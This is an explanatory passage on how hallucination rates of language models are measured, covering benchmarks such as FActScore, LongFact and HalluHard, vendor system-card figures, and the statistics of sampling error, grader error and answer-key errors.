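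The company Vectara has run a simpler test since 2023. It asks a model to summarise a passage using only that passage, then gives both texts to a classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. The classifier scores the whole summary between 0 and 1, and one that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's published rate is therefore the share of summaries, rather than of individual claims, that count as hallucinations. Vectara also publishes how often each model produced a summary and how long its summaries were. The length is useful because a shorter summary has fewer chances to go wrong.

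Vectara runs models at temperature 0 where it can, which rules out sampling as a cause of those models' errors. In November 2025, the company replaced its short passages with a larger set of longer documents, and most models' hallucination rates rose. Rates from before and after the change are not comparable, even for the same model.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HalluHard* that tests of this kind measure both hallucination and instruction-following. A model that adds a true fact from memory has failed to follow the instruction to use only the document, but it hasn't necessarily made anything up. Document tests are therefore a limited measure of a model's tendency to invent things. This limitation matters less to a user who needs a faithful summary, since the added fact is still a fault.

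### Checking long answers against search results

A biography written from memory has no source document, so the grader has to find the evidence. FActScore (2023) used an approach that later methods followed. It asked models for biographies, split each one into single-fact statements, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one statement about her birthplace and another about her prizes, so the model still gets credit for one if the other is wrong. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time.

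LongFact, a set of prompts from 2024, asks for detailed answers about particular things, such as people or places, and about broad concepts. No single encyclopedia covers all these topics, so LongFact's creators built an automatic grader called SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. According to Fan and colleagues, a language model extracts the individual facts from a response and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. For each fact, it writes a Google query, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the fact.

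SAFE checks claims against search-result snippets, not the full pages. If the evidence is in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long PDF, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look supported. Fan and colleagues point out that both problems get worse with specialised claims, which often depend on a precise definition or a detail deep in a document.

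More recent graders open web pages to check claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing published at its release, describes how OpenAI used its o3 model to grade responses on the LongFact and FActScore tests. First, o3 listed the factual claims in a response that were relevant to the prompt. Separate copies of o3 then received the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full response, looked up the claims with a browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

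A model can lower its claim-level error rate by making fewer claims, just as it can in a closed-book test by abstaining. The metric introduced with LongFact therefore combines the share of facts that are correct with the number of supported facts relative to a target. Without a measure of quantity, a biography of one correct sentence would score higher than a full page with a single wrong date.

### From wrong claims to wrong responses

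Suppose that a response contains $n$ claims, that each is wrong with probability $q$, and that the errors are independent, so one wrong claim makes the others no more likely to be wrong. Each claim is right with probability $1-q$, and all $n$ are right with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one error is then

$$P(\text{at least one wrong claim})=1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of claims that are wrong | 1 claim | 10 claims | 50 claims |
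| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

A model that gets 99% of its claims right would still make an error in about two of every five answers with 50 claims.

Real errors are rarely independent, so the share of responses containing an error depends on how the errors cluster. In 100 responses of ten claims each, with 10% of all claims wrong, that share is 10% if the 100 wrong claims fill ten responses, about 65% if errors are independent, and 100% if each response contains one wrong claim. In general, if every response has $n$ claims and a fraction $q$ of all claims are wrong, the share of responses with an error can range from $q$ to $nq$ (up to 100%).

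Errors are likely to cluster. A model with little information about a person will probably get several details of their biography wrong. The model also generates each token from the text so far, so a biography that starts with the wrong profession will probably continue with details that fit that profession.

### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT traffic

In August 2025, OpenAI published claim-level and response-level error rates for the same responses. It ran four models, with web browsing enabled, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model with web access extracted the factual claims and checked them for major and minor errors. When people checked the claims, they agreed with the checking model 75% of the time. The claim-level rate counts both major and minor errors, while the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error.

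The table uses the figures in OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The asterisks mark the share of responses that would contain an error of any kind if the formula held. OpenAI published the number of correct claims per response, so the total, $n$, has to be calculated. For o3, 7.7 correct claims made up 87.3% of the total, which gives $n=7.7/0.873$, or about 8.8.

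| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, from the formula | Responses with a major error, as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70%* | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29%* | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66%* | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48%* | 11.6% |

The formula gives about three times the measured figure for o3 and six times for gpt-5-thinking. Much of the gap arises because the formula counts responses whose only error is minor, while the measurement does not. Clustering accounts for some of the rest.

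We can roughly estimate how much each explanation could contribute by assuming that it is the only one that applies. If errors didn't cluster at all, about 2.8% of o3's claims, or a little over a fifth of its wrong claims, would have to contain major errors to produce the measured 22.0%. For gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong claims would be about a seventh. Both fractions are plausible.

If every error was instead major, all the wrong claims would have to be in 4.8% of the responses. The average gpt-5-thinking response had about 0.34 wrong claims, so each of those responses would contain about seven. The average response had only seven and a half claims in total, so almost everything in the bad responses would have to be wrong unless they were unusually long. Clustering alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and many of the model's wrong claims were probably minor errors in responses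 that the second measure didn't count.

When responses vary in length, using the average number of claims also makes the formula overestimate how many responses contain an error. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, half the responses have one claim and the other half have 15. The average is eight claims, for which the formula gives 57%. Applying it to each group separately gives 10% and 79%, or about 45% overall. Chat traffic mixes quick replies with long explanations, so this probably affects OpenAI's data too.

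The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are close only by coincidence. Of its claims, 4.5% were wrong, counting trivial errors, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. The choice of measure also affects how large the improvement over o3 looks. The share of claims that were wrong was 65% lower than o3's, while the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower.

### Later system cards

The next system cards show that hallucination rates are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card reported a hallucination rate of 0.8% of claims for that model, with a major error in 5.8% of responses. The same comparison gave GPT-5 Thinking 1.1% and 7.3%, although OpenAI had published 4.5% and 4.8% for it in August. Its claim-level rate had fallen by three-quarters while its response-level rate had risen by half, more likely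 because the prompts, the grader or the counting method changed than because the model did.

In 2026, OpenAI switched to prompts chosen because models tend to fail on them. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it used conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

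Random sampling alone would explain part of a lower repeat rate. If a model makes a particular mistake in 30% of its attempts at a question, a user will flag one of the bad attempts, but the same model would avoid the mistake 70% of the time if asked again. OpenAI partly accounts for this by comparing two models on the same conversations. But conversations selected for the failures of older models overrepresent those models' weak points, which gives an advantage to a new model with different ones.

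OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had an error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The rate for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. The accompanying announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), counts responses with at least one factual error. On financial, medical and legal prompts, such responses were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna.

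These are relative reductions, so they don't show how often the newer models are wrong. A 60% reduction could take a rate from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. OpenAI also warns that the underlying rates come from deliberately difficult prompts and don't reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. Reducing the August 2025 figures by 60% would not give a valid estimate of ChatGPT's error rate in 2026.

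OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) again reports results on the user-flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their GPT-5.6 counterparts. These releases consistently show improvement, but none of their tests follows up the 2025 measurement on representative traffic.

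### Conversations with citations

HalluHard, Fan and colleagues' benchmark, tests conversations instead of single answers and produces much higher hallucination rates. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question asks whether a court should admit testimony that a defendant had talked of visiting his mother in a distant city. The researchers based half the research questions on well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on obscure ones with 5 to 30.

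After the model answers the opening question, another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, reading the conversation before each one, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations. To limit costs, the researchers ran 100 opening questions in each of the three non-coding subjects and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per response. Sampling gives long and short answers equal weight, but a model gets no credit for providing more information.

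The grader extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for evidence in up to five rounds, stopping once it has enough. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs and pick out the relevant passages. It then decides whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

In one of the researchers' examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but the benchmark's creators required answers that would not change over time. A grader who didn't open the paper could easily accept the claim. A true claim can also fail the test, because a correct statement about the law counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to a nonexistent case.

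Coding answers seldom have citations, so the grader looks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, and fails the whole response if it finds one. The overall average therefore combines the share of claims that are hallucinated in three subjects with the share of responses that fail in coding. At these error rates, the two measures can differ widely. If 30% of claims were hallucinations and errors were independent, 83% of responses with five claims would contain at least one.

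| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The table shows how these models from late 2025 did under a demanding standard. Without search, a model has to recall both a specialised fact and a source that contains it. A rate of 84% on research questions doesn't mean that 84% of what the model wrote about research was false.

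In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, since the whole conversation is part of the prompt for each new answer. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. In coding, rates fell in later turns, apparently because conversations that started with a broad request to build something narrowed to fixing one function, which gave models less opportunity to make things up.

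Reasoning before answering usually lowered hallucination rates, but more reasoning didn't always lower them further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. It also cited more sources and made more claims as reasoning increased, which gave it more opportunities for error. Temperature made little difference to the rates. If unlikely tokens caused most of these errors, lowering the temperature should have reduced them noticeably.

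Fan and colleagues also tested when models invent an answer and when they abstain, using 350 short questions. Some questions were about made-up artworks and papers. Others, worded the same way, were about real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries. Models abstained more often on the made-up items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that the training data contains some trace of obscure works, enough for models to attempt an answer but too little to get it right, and no trace of made-up ones.

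### Whether web search lowers the rate

Search helps most with short questions that have a single findable answer. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% wrongly without search. Fan and colleagues report 95.1% accuracy with search, so at most 4.9% of answers were wrong. They note that about 3% of the benchmark's reference answers may contain errors, which leaves little room for further improvement.

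For longer answers, the benefit of browsing depends on the question. OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore prompts with and without browsing and published claim-level error rates in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On FActScore's biographies, browsing cut o3's rate from 24.2% to 5.7% and gpt-5-thinking's from 3.7% to 1.0%. On LongFact's questions about broad concepts, it cut o3's rate only from 5.9% to 4.5% and gpt-5-thinking's from 1.1% to 0.7%. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles that a model may not have learned but can look up, while general explanations rely more on material that appears often in its training data.

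Search also lowered both averages on HalluHard, by half for Opus 4.5 and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. But two of the eight rates in the table rose, from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on coding and from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases. These increases are small and may be noise.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated citations that were wrong from citations that didn't support the claim:

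| Model | Wrong reference | Source does not support the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the invented references from both models. It did less to make claims match their sources, particularly for GPT-5.2-thinking, which still misdescribed its source in about half of its claims. Many of the errors that remain when a model can search are the kind that document tests measure, in which the answer departs from the available text.

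Opus's lower hallucination rate may come partly from choosing sources it could read in full, even where the original research paper would have been a better authority. Opus relied more on encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details.

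## How precisely a hallucination rate can be known

A published hallucination rate is an estimate of how often a model goes wrong on a whole class of questions, based on a limited set of them and usually one answer to each. The grader makes mistakes, and the answer key may contain some too. Simple arithmetic gives the rough size of the error from each source, and when hallucinations are rare, the error can be larger than the rate itself.

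### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different draw would have given a somewhat different rate. If a fraction $r$ of $n$ independent responses are wrong, the standard error of that fraction is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval is $r \pm 1.96\,SE$. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate for the whole pool.

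Suppose a researcher tests a model on 600 questions and it matches Claude Fable 5.2's scores on AA-Omniscience, 79% right and about 12% wrong. The conditional hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it depends on only 126 responses, of which 72 are wrong.

| Measure | Value | Responses counted, of 600 | 95% margin | 95% margin with 3,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79% | 600 | ±3.3 points | ±1.5 points |
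| Wrong-answer share | 12% | 600 | ±2.6 points | ±1.2 points |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 57% | 126 | ±8.6 points | ±3.9 points |

The conditional rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 66%. A researcher needs four times as many questions to halve the margin. The conditional rate gets harder to measure as models improve, because fewer responses count toward it. At 95% accuracy, 600 questions would leave 30 responses without a correct answer, and the margin on a rate of 57% would be about 18 points.

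The formula assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. The assumption does little harm for 72 wrong answers out of 126, because that rate is near 50%. For 5 out of 126, the formula gives an interval of 0.6% to 7.4%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable for rates near zero, runs from 1.7% to 9.0%.

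With no failures at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is plainly wrong. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a model that makes no errors on 100 questions could still have an error rate of 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without an error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wilson interval of 97.3% to 100% for several models that gave at least one right answer in all 136 groups of tasks. The rule of three gives a slightly higher lower limit, 97.8%, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

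### Related questions and comparisons between models

All these margins assume that the responses are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions, and a model that fails one question in a group is more likely to fail the others. Miller measured the effect using Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and a version that allows for the groups gave 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the groups nearly doubled the standard error.

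Claims from the same answer form groups too. For HalluHard, the benchmark of conversations with citations, the researchers checked at most 1,500 claims in each non-coding subject, up to 15 from each conversation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two claims in the same group and $m$ is the size of the group, $n$ claims are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only a guess, 1,500 claims would be worth about 400, and the margin on a rate of 30% would grow from 2.3 points to 4.5.

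A difference between two rates is less certain than either rate, because both contribute error. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}$. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was 2.1 points higher with web search than without it. Even if all 1,500 claims were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.4 points, so the rise does not show that search made the model worse. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 had a conditional rate of 57% and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 50%. That gap would be within the margin of error on a test of 600 questions but not on one of 3,000.

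Researchers who have each model's answers to the individual questions can compare two models more precisely. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and averaging those differences. If the models have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the standard error of the difference by about 30%. The method works for accuracy and the wrong-answer share, but not directly for the conditional rate, which covers a different set of questions for each model.

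### Grader error

More questions reduce sampling error but do nothing about a grader that makes systematic mistakes. Suppose that the grader flags a fraction $s$ of the real hallucinations (its sensitivity) and a fraction $f$ of the acceptable responses (its false-alarm rate). If the true hallucination rate is $t$, the rate the grader reports is

$$o = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

The first term is the real hallucinations it catches, and the second is the acceptable responses it flags by mistake. Solving for $t$ gives

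$$t=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 3% flags 5% of responses as hallucinations, the true rate is $(0.05-0.03)/(0.90-0.03)$, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 responses, 23 are hallucinations, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 977 acceptable responses, so more than half of the 50 flagged responses are fine, although the grader classifies about 97% of all responses correctly.

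The same grader would understate a true rate above 23% and overstate one below it. Its false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is $f/(f+1-s)$, which is 23% here. As models improve, a fixed grader therefore overstates their hallucination rates more and more, which makes progress look smaller than it is.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. People label a sample of responses, and the researchers compare those labels with the grader's to estimate $s$ and $f$. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty in both estimates. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones, intervals based on uncorrected scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did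 about 95% of the time.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the reported rate. For the grader above, a true rate of at most 2% corresponds to a reported rate of at most 4.7%.

When a hallucination rate is low, the accuracy of its correction depends on how accurately the false-alarm rate is known. If people label 100 acceptable responses and find that the grader flagged three, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the corrected hallucination rate in the example is 4.5%. At 5%, it is zero, and above that the formula gives a negative number. A hundred labels are therefore too few to determine whether this model hallucinates in 4.5% of its responses or hardly ever.

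### Agreement between graders and people

Researchers usually publish how often a grader agrees with people, rather than its sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The agreement rate can mislead when hallucinations are rare. If 5% of responses are hallucinations, a grader that never flags anything agrees with correct labels 95% of the time. Some researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader in this example has a kappa of 0.

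Agreement between graders is highest on short answers with a clear reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers without seeing the verdicts of the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kappa was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each person, and 0.95 between the two people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two model graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses to factual questions. This is weaker evidence that the verdicts were right than agreement with people, because two models can make the same mistake.

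Answers that need more interpretation give lower figures, and the errors can lean either way. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, reports that its grader agreed with two reviewers on 89.5% and 87% of the items, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of the grader's mistakes were lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the grader was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, as this breakdown shows:

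| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader marked 37.9% of the answers incorrect, while people marked 28.0% incorrect. The grader rejected 97% of the answers that people rejected, but also 15% of those they accepted, often because an accurate answer lacked detail. The measured error rate was therefore about a third too high.

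The same detector can overcount one kind of hallucination and undercount another. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) checks an automatic detector of invented numbers in financial text against human judgments on a sample of 50. For the most overt hallucinations, the detector missed only 1.1% but wrongly flagged 13.0% of acceptable outputs, mostly because it reacted to amounts written as "$X million" that were faithful to the source. It missed 46.6% of a subtler kind, in which the size of a number lacks support. Leaving false alarms aside, the true rate of that kind would be nearly twice the measured rate.

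A grader's errors also depend on whether it has a reference answer. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders without one tend to accept wrong answers, while graders with one can reject a correct answer because it is less specific than the reference or gives only some of the valid answers.

The 75% agreement between people and OpenAI's factuality grader is low compared with these figures, though claims from real conversations are also harder to check. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than people did, so human judgments are not a perfect standard. But disagreement on 25% of claims is large when the rates being measured are between 4.5% and 12.9%.

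The agreement figure is also hard to reconcile with those rates. People and the grader disagreed on 25% of claims. If the grader flags 10% of claims, at most 10% can be claims that it flagged and people accepted. At least 15% must then be claims that the grader accepted and people rejected, which would make up most of the disagreements. OpenAI's description suggests the reverse. A likely explanation is that the validation sample contained a much higher share of flagged claims than normal traffic does. The agreement figure doesn't separate false alarms from misses, so an outsider can't use it to correct OpenAI's rates.

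### Where the correction fails

The correction divides by $s-f$, the grader's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is known as Youden's J. When a grader is only slightly better than chance, J is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J before relying on a corrected score.

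Fiedler also shows that a comparison between models can go wrong if researchers estimate a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 4%, and the grader catches 90% of hallucinations from either. However, it wrongly flags 2% of the first model's acceptable responses and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second phrases things unusually. In total, the grader flags 5.5% of the first model's responses and 8.4% of the second's. If the researchers use the first model's error rates to correct both figures, they get 4% and 7.3%, and the second model appears to hallucinate nearly twice as often.

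In practice, a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The gap between the grader's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for one model's answers, barely distinguishable from chance, and 0.38 for the other's. A comparison that assumed the same error rates for both models indicated, with apparent confidence, that the less accurate model was better.

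Newer methods, such as prediction-powered inference, are more stable. Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's rate on the whole test and adds the average difference between people's labels and the grader's in a labelled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that refined versions give intervals about a third as wide as those from the 1978 formula. Lee and colleagues object that this approach, unlike the older formula, becomes biased if hallucinations are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the test. Labelling a random sample of each model's own test responses avoids both this bias and the older formula's instability, but it takes more human work.

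If people are already labelling responses, their labels alone can be used to estimate the rate. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven graders they tried met that condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

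A grader that follows its instructions perfectly will still mark a true answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the keys in a test are wrong, roughly the share suspected in SimpleQA. A model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on 3% of them, and its conditional hallucination rate would be measured as 100%. The effect is smaller for a model marked right on 79% of questions and wrong on 12%. If it gave the true answer to four-fifths of the questions with wrong keys, its real wrong-answer share would be 9.6% and its conditional rate about 52% instead of 57%.

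Test designers can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys by keeping only the questions that models fail. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that a model fails all 30 along with 10% of the rest. The designer keeps 127 questions, and 24% of them have wrong keys.

Kelly and colleagues selected tasks for their benchmark in this way and then audited them. They removed 115 of the 251 groups of tasks that had passed a check with human solvers. Wrong reference answers were only one of the reasons, which also included ambiguous wording or images, grading problems and rewordings that changed the task. After the audit, they used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the models' failures, and it flagged about 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct.

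Leaked questions push the rate down instead. If a test's questions and answers get into the training data, a model can reproduce the answers without knowing much else about the subject. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its successor has memorised a random 30% of the test but is otherwise the same, so it gets 65 right, gets 14 wrong and abstains on 21. The wrong-answer share falls from 20% to 14%, while the conditional rate stays at 40%. A leak can therefore look like a large gain in knowledge with no change in the model's tendency to abstain.

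The main defence is to keep questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with most of AA-Omniscience. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and withheld the rest.

### Repeated answers to the same question

Most tests collect one answer per question, so they cannot distinguish a model that always fails on a few questions from one that occasionally fails on all of them. If one model gives a wrong answer to the same 10% of questions every time, and another has a 10% chance of a wrong answer on every question, both will have a measured rate of about 10%. But if users ask each question five times, the first model will give at least one wrong answer on 10% of the questions and the second on 41%.

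Random variation between answers also adds noise to the measured rate. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating error bars, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the estimate by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers cannot reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

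Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise. For example, if a model's probability of giving the right answer is spread evenly between one third and 100% across the questions on a true-or-false test, it averages 67% correct at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it scores 75%, because it gets every question right where that probability is above 50% and every other question wrong. Lowering the temperature has changed the quantity being measured, and a single greedy run doesn't show how often the model's answers would vary at its normal setting.

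Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind, measures this variation directly. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original task and three close variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. People working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original tasks right. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, using the developers' default decoding settings.

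They then calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six for each prompt would all be right, and multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family. A family gets full credit only if the model is right in all 24 runs. If it fails one, the chance of drawing four correct answers to that prompt is 5 in 15, and the family's score falls to 33%.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four right | All four right | All 16 right in a family |
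| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, that average would have been about 60%. The actual average is higher because failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it failed only sometimes. This split varies by model. Astra's first three figures are almost equal, so it nearly always either solves a prompt or fails it repeatedly, while Luna often gives both right and wrong answers to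 the same prompt.

Failures depended on a prompt's wording as well as on chance. Each of the top 12 models failed only one of the four prompts in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any failure, and it solved the other three in every run. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

These results are evidence about reliability more than recall. The tasks are elementary, the researchers chose them because models had failed them, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. Only 12 prompts test whether the model recognises that something did not happen or does not exist, which is the category closest to a test for invented facts. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points on the strictest measure. The scores therefore don't give a hallucination rate, but they show how much unreliability a single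 attempt can miss, even on easy questions.

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact studied how chatbots' answers to factual questions vary over time. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks (five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) and annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many answers as accurate and reliable, but also reports outdated information that chatbots presented as current, clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", and one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

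Repeating those 22 questions over ten weeks provides a good deal of information about them, but little about how common such changes are across all questions. A changed answer can also have several causes. The chatbot may have drawn different tokens from the same distribution or found different web pages, or its developer may have updated the model overnight.

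## How an unlikely token leads to an unsupported statement

Sampling can make a model give a wrong answer to a question that it usually gets right. At each step the model assigns a small probability to each of many unsuitable tokens, and the software occasionally draws one. If that token is part of a name, a date or a number, the resulting statement can be false, and the model then continues from it as it would from any other text.

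### Why unsuitable tokens keep some probability

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 90%, 13.8 for one in a million, and infinite for zero. Ruling out a token that later turns up therefore raises the loss far more than hedging does. A model that reserves 1% of its probability for surprises adds only about 0.01 to its loss on an ordinary token.

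Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat the learned distribution as a mixture:

$$P_\theta(x\mid c)=\lambda_c\,P^*(x\mid c)+(1-\lambda_c)\,Q(x\mid c)$$

Here $c$ is the text so far, $x$ is a candidate token, $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution and $P^*$ is the true one. $Q$ is a smoothing distribution that spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. The weight $\lambda_c$ is usually close to 1. If $\lambda_c$ is 0.9 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, smoothing adds about two in a million to each token's probability, for a total of 10% across the vocabulary.

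$P^*$ is "true" in the sense that it describes how text of the kind in the training data continues, whether or not that text is factually correct. A popular misconception can therefore have a high probability under $P^*$, and a model that recovered $P^*$ perfectly would still repeat misconceptions.

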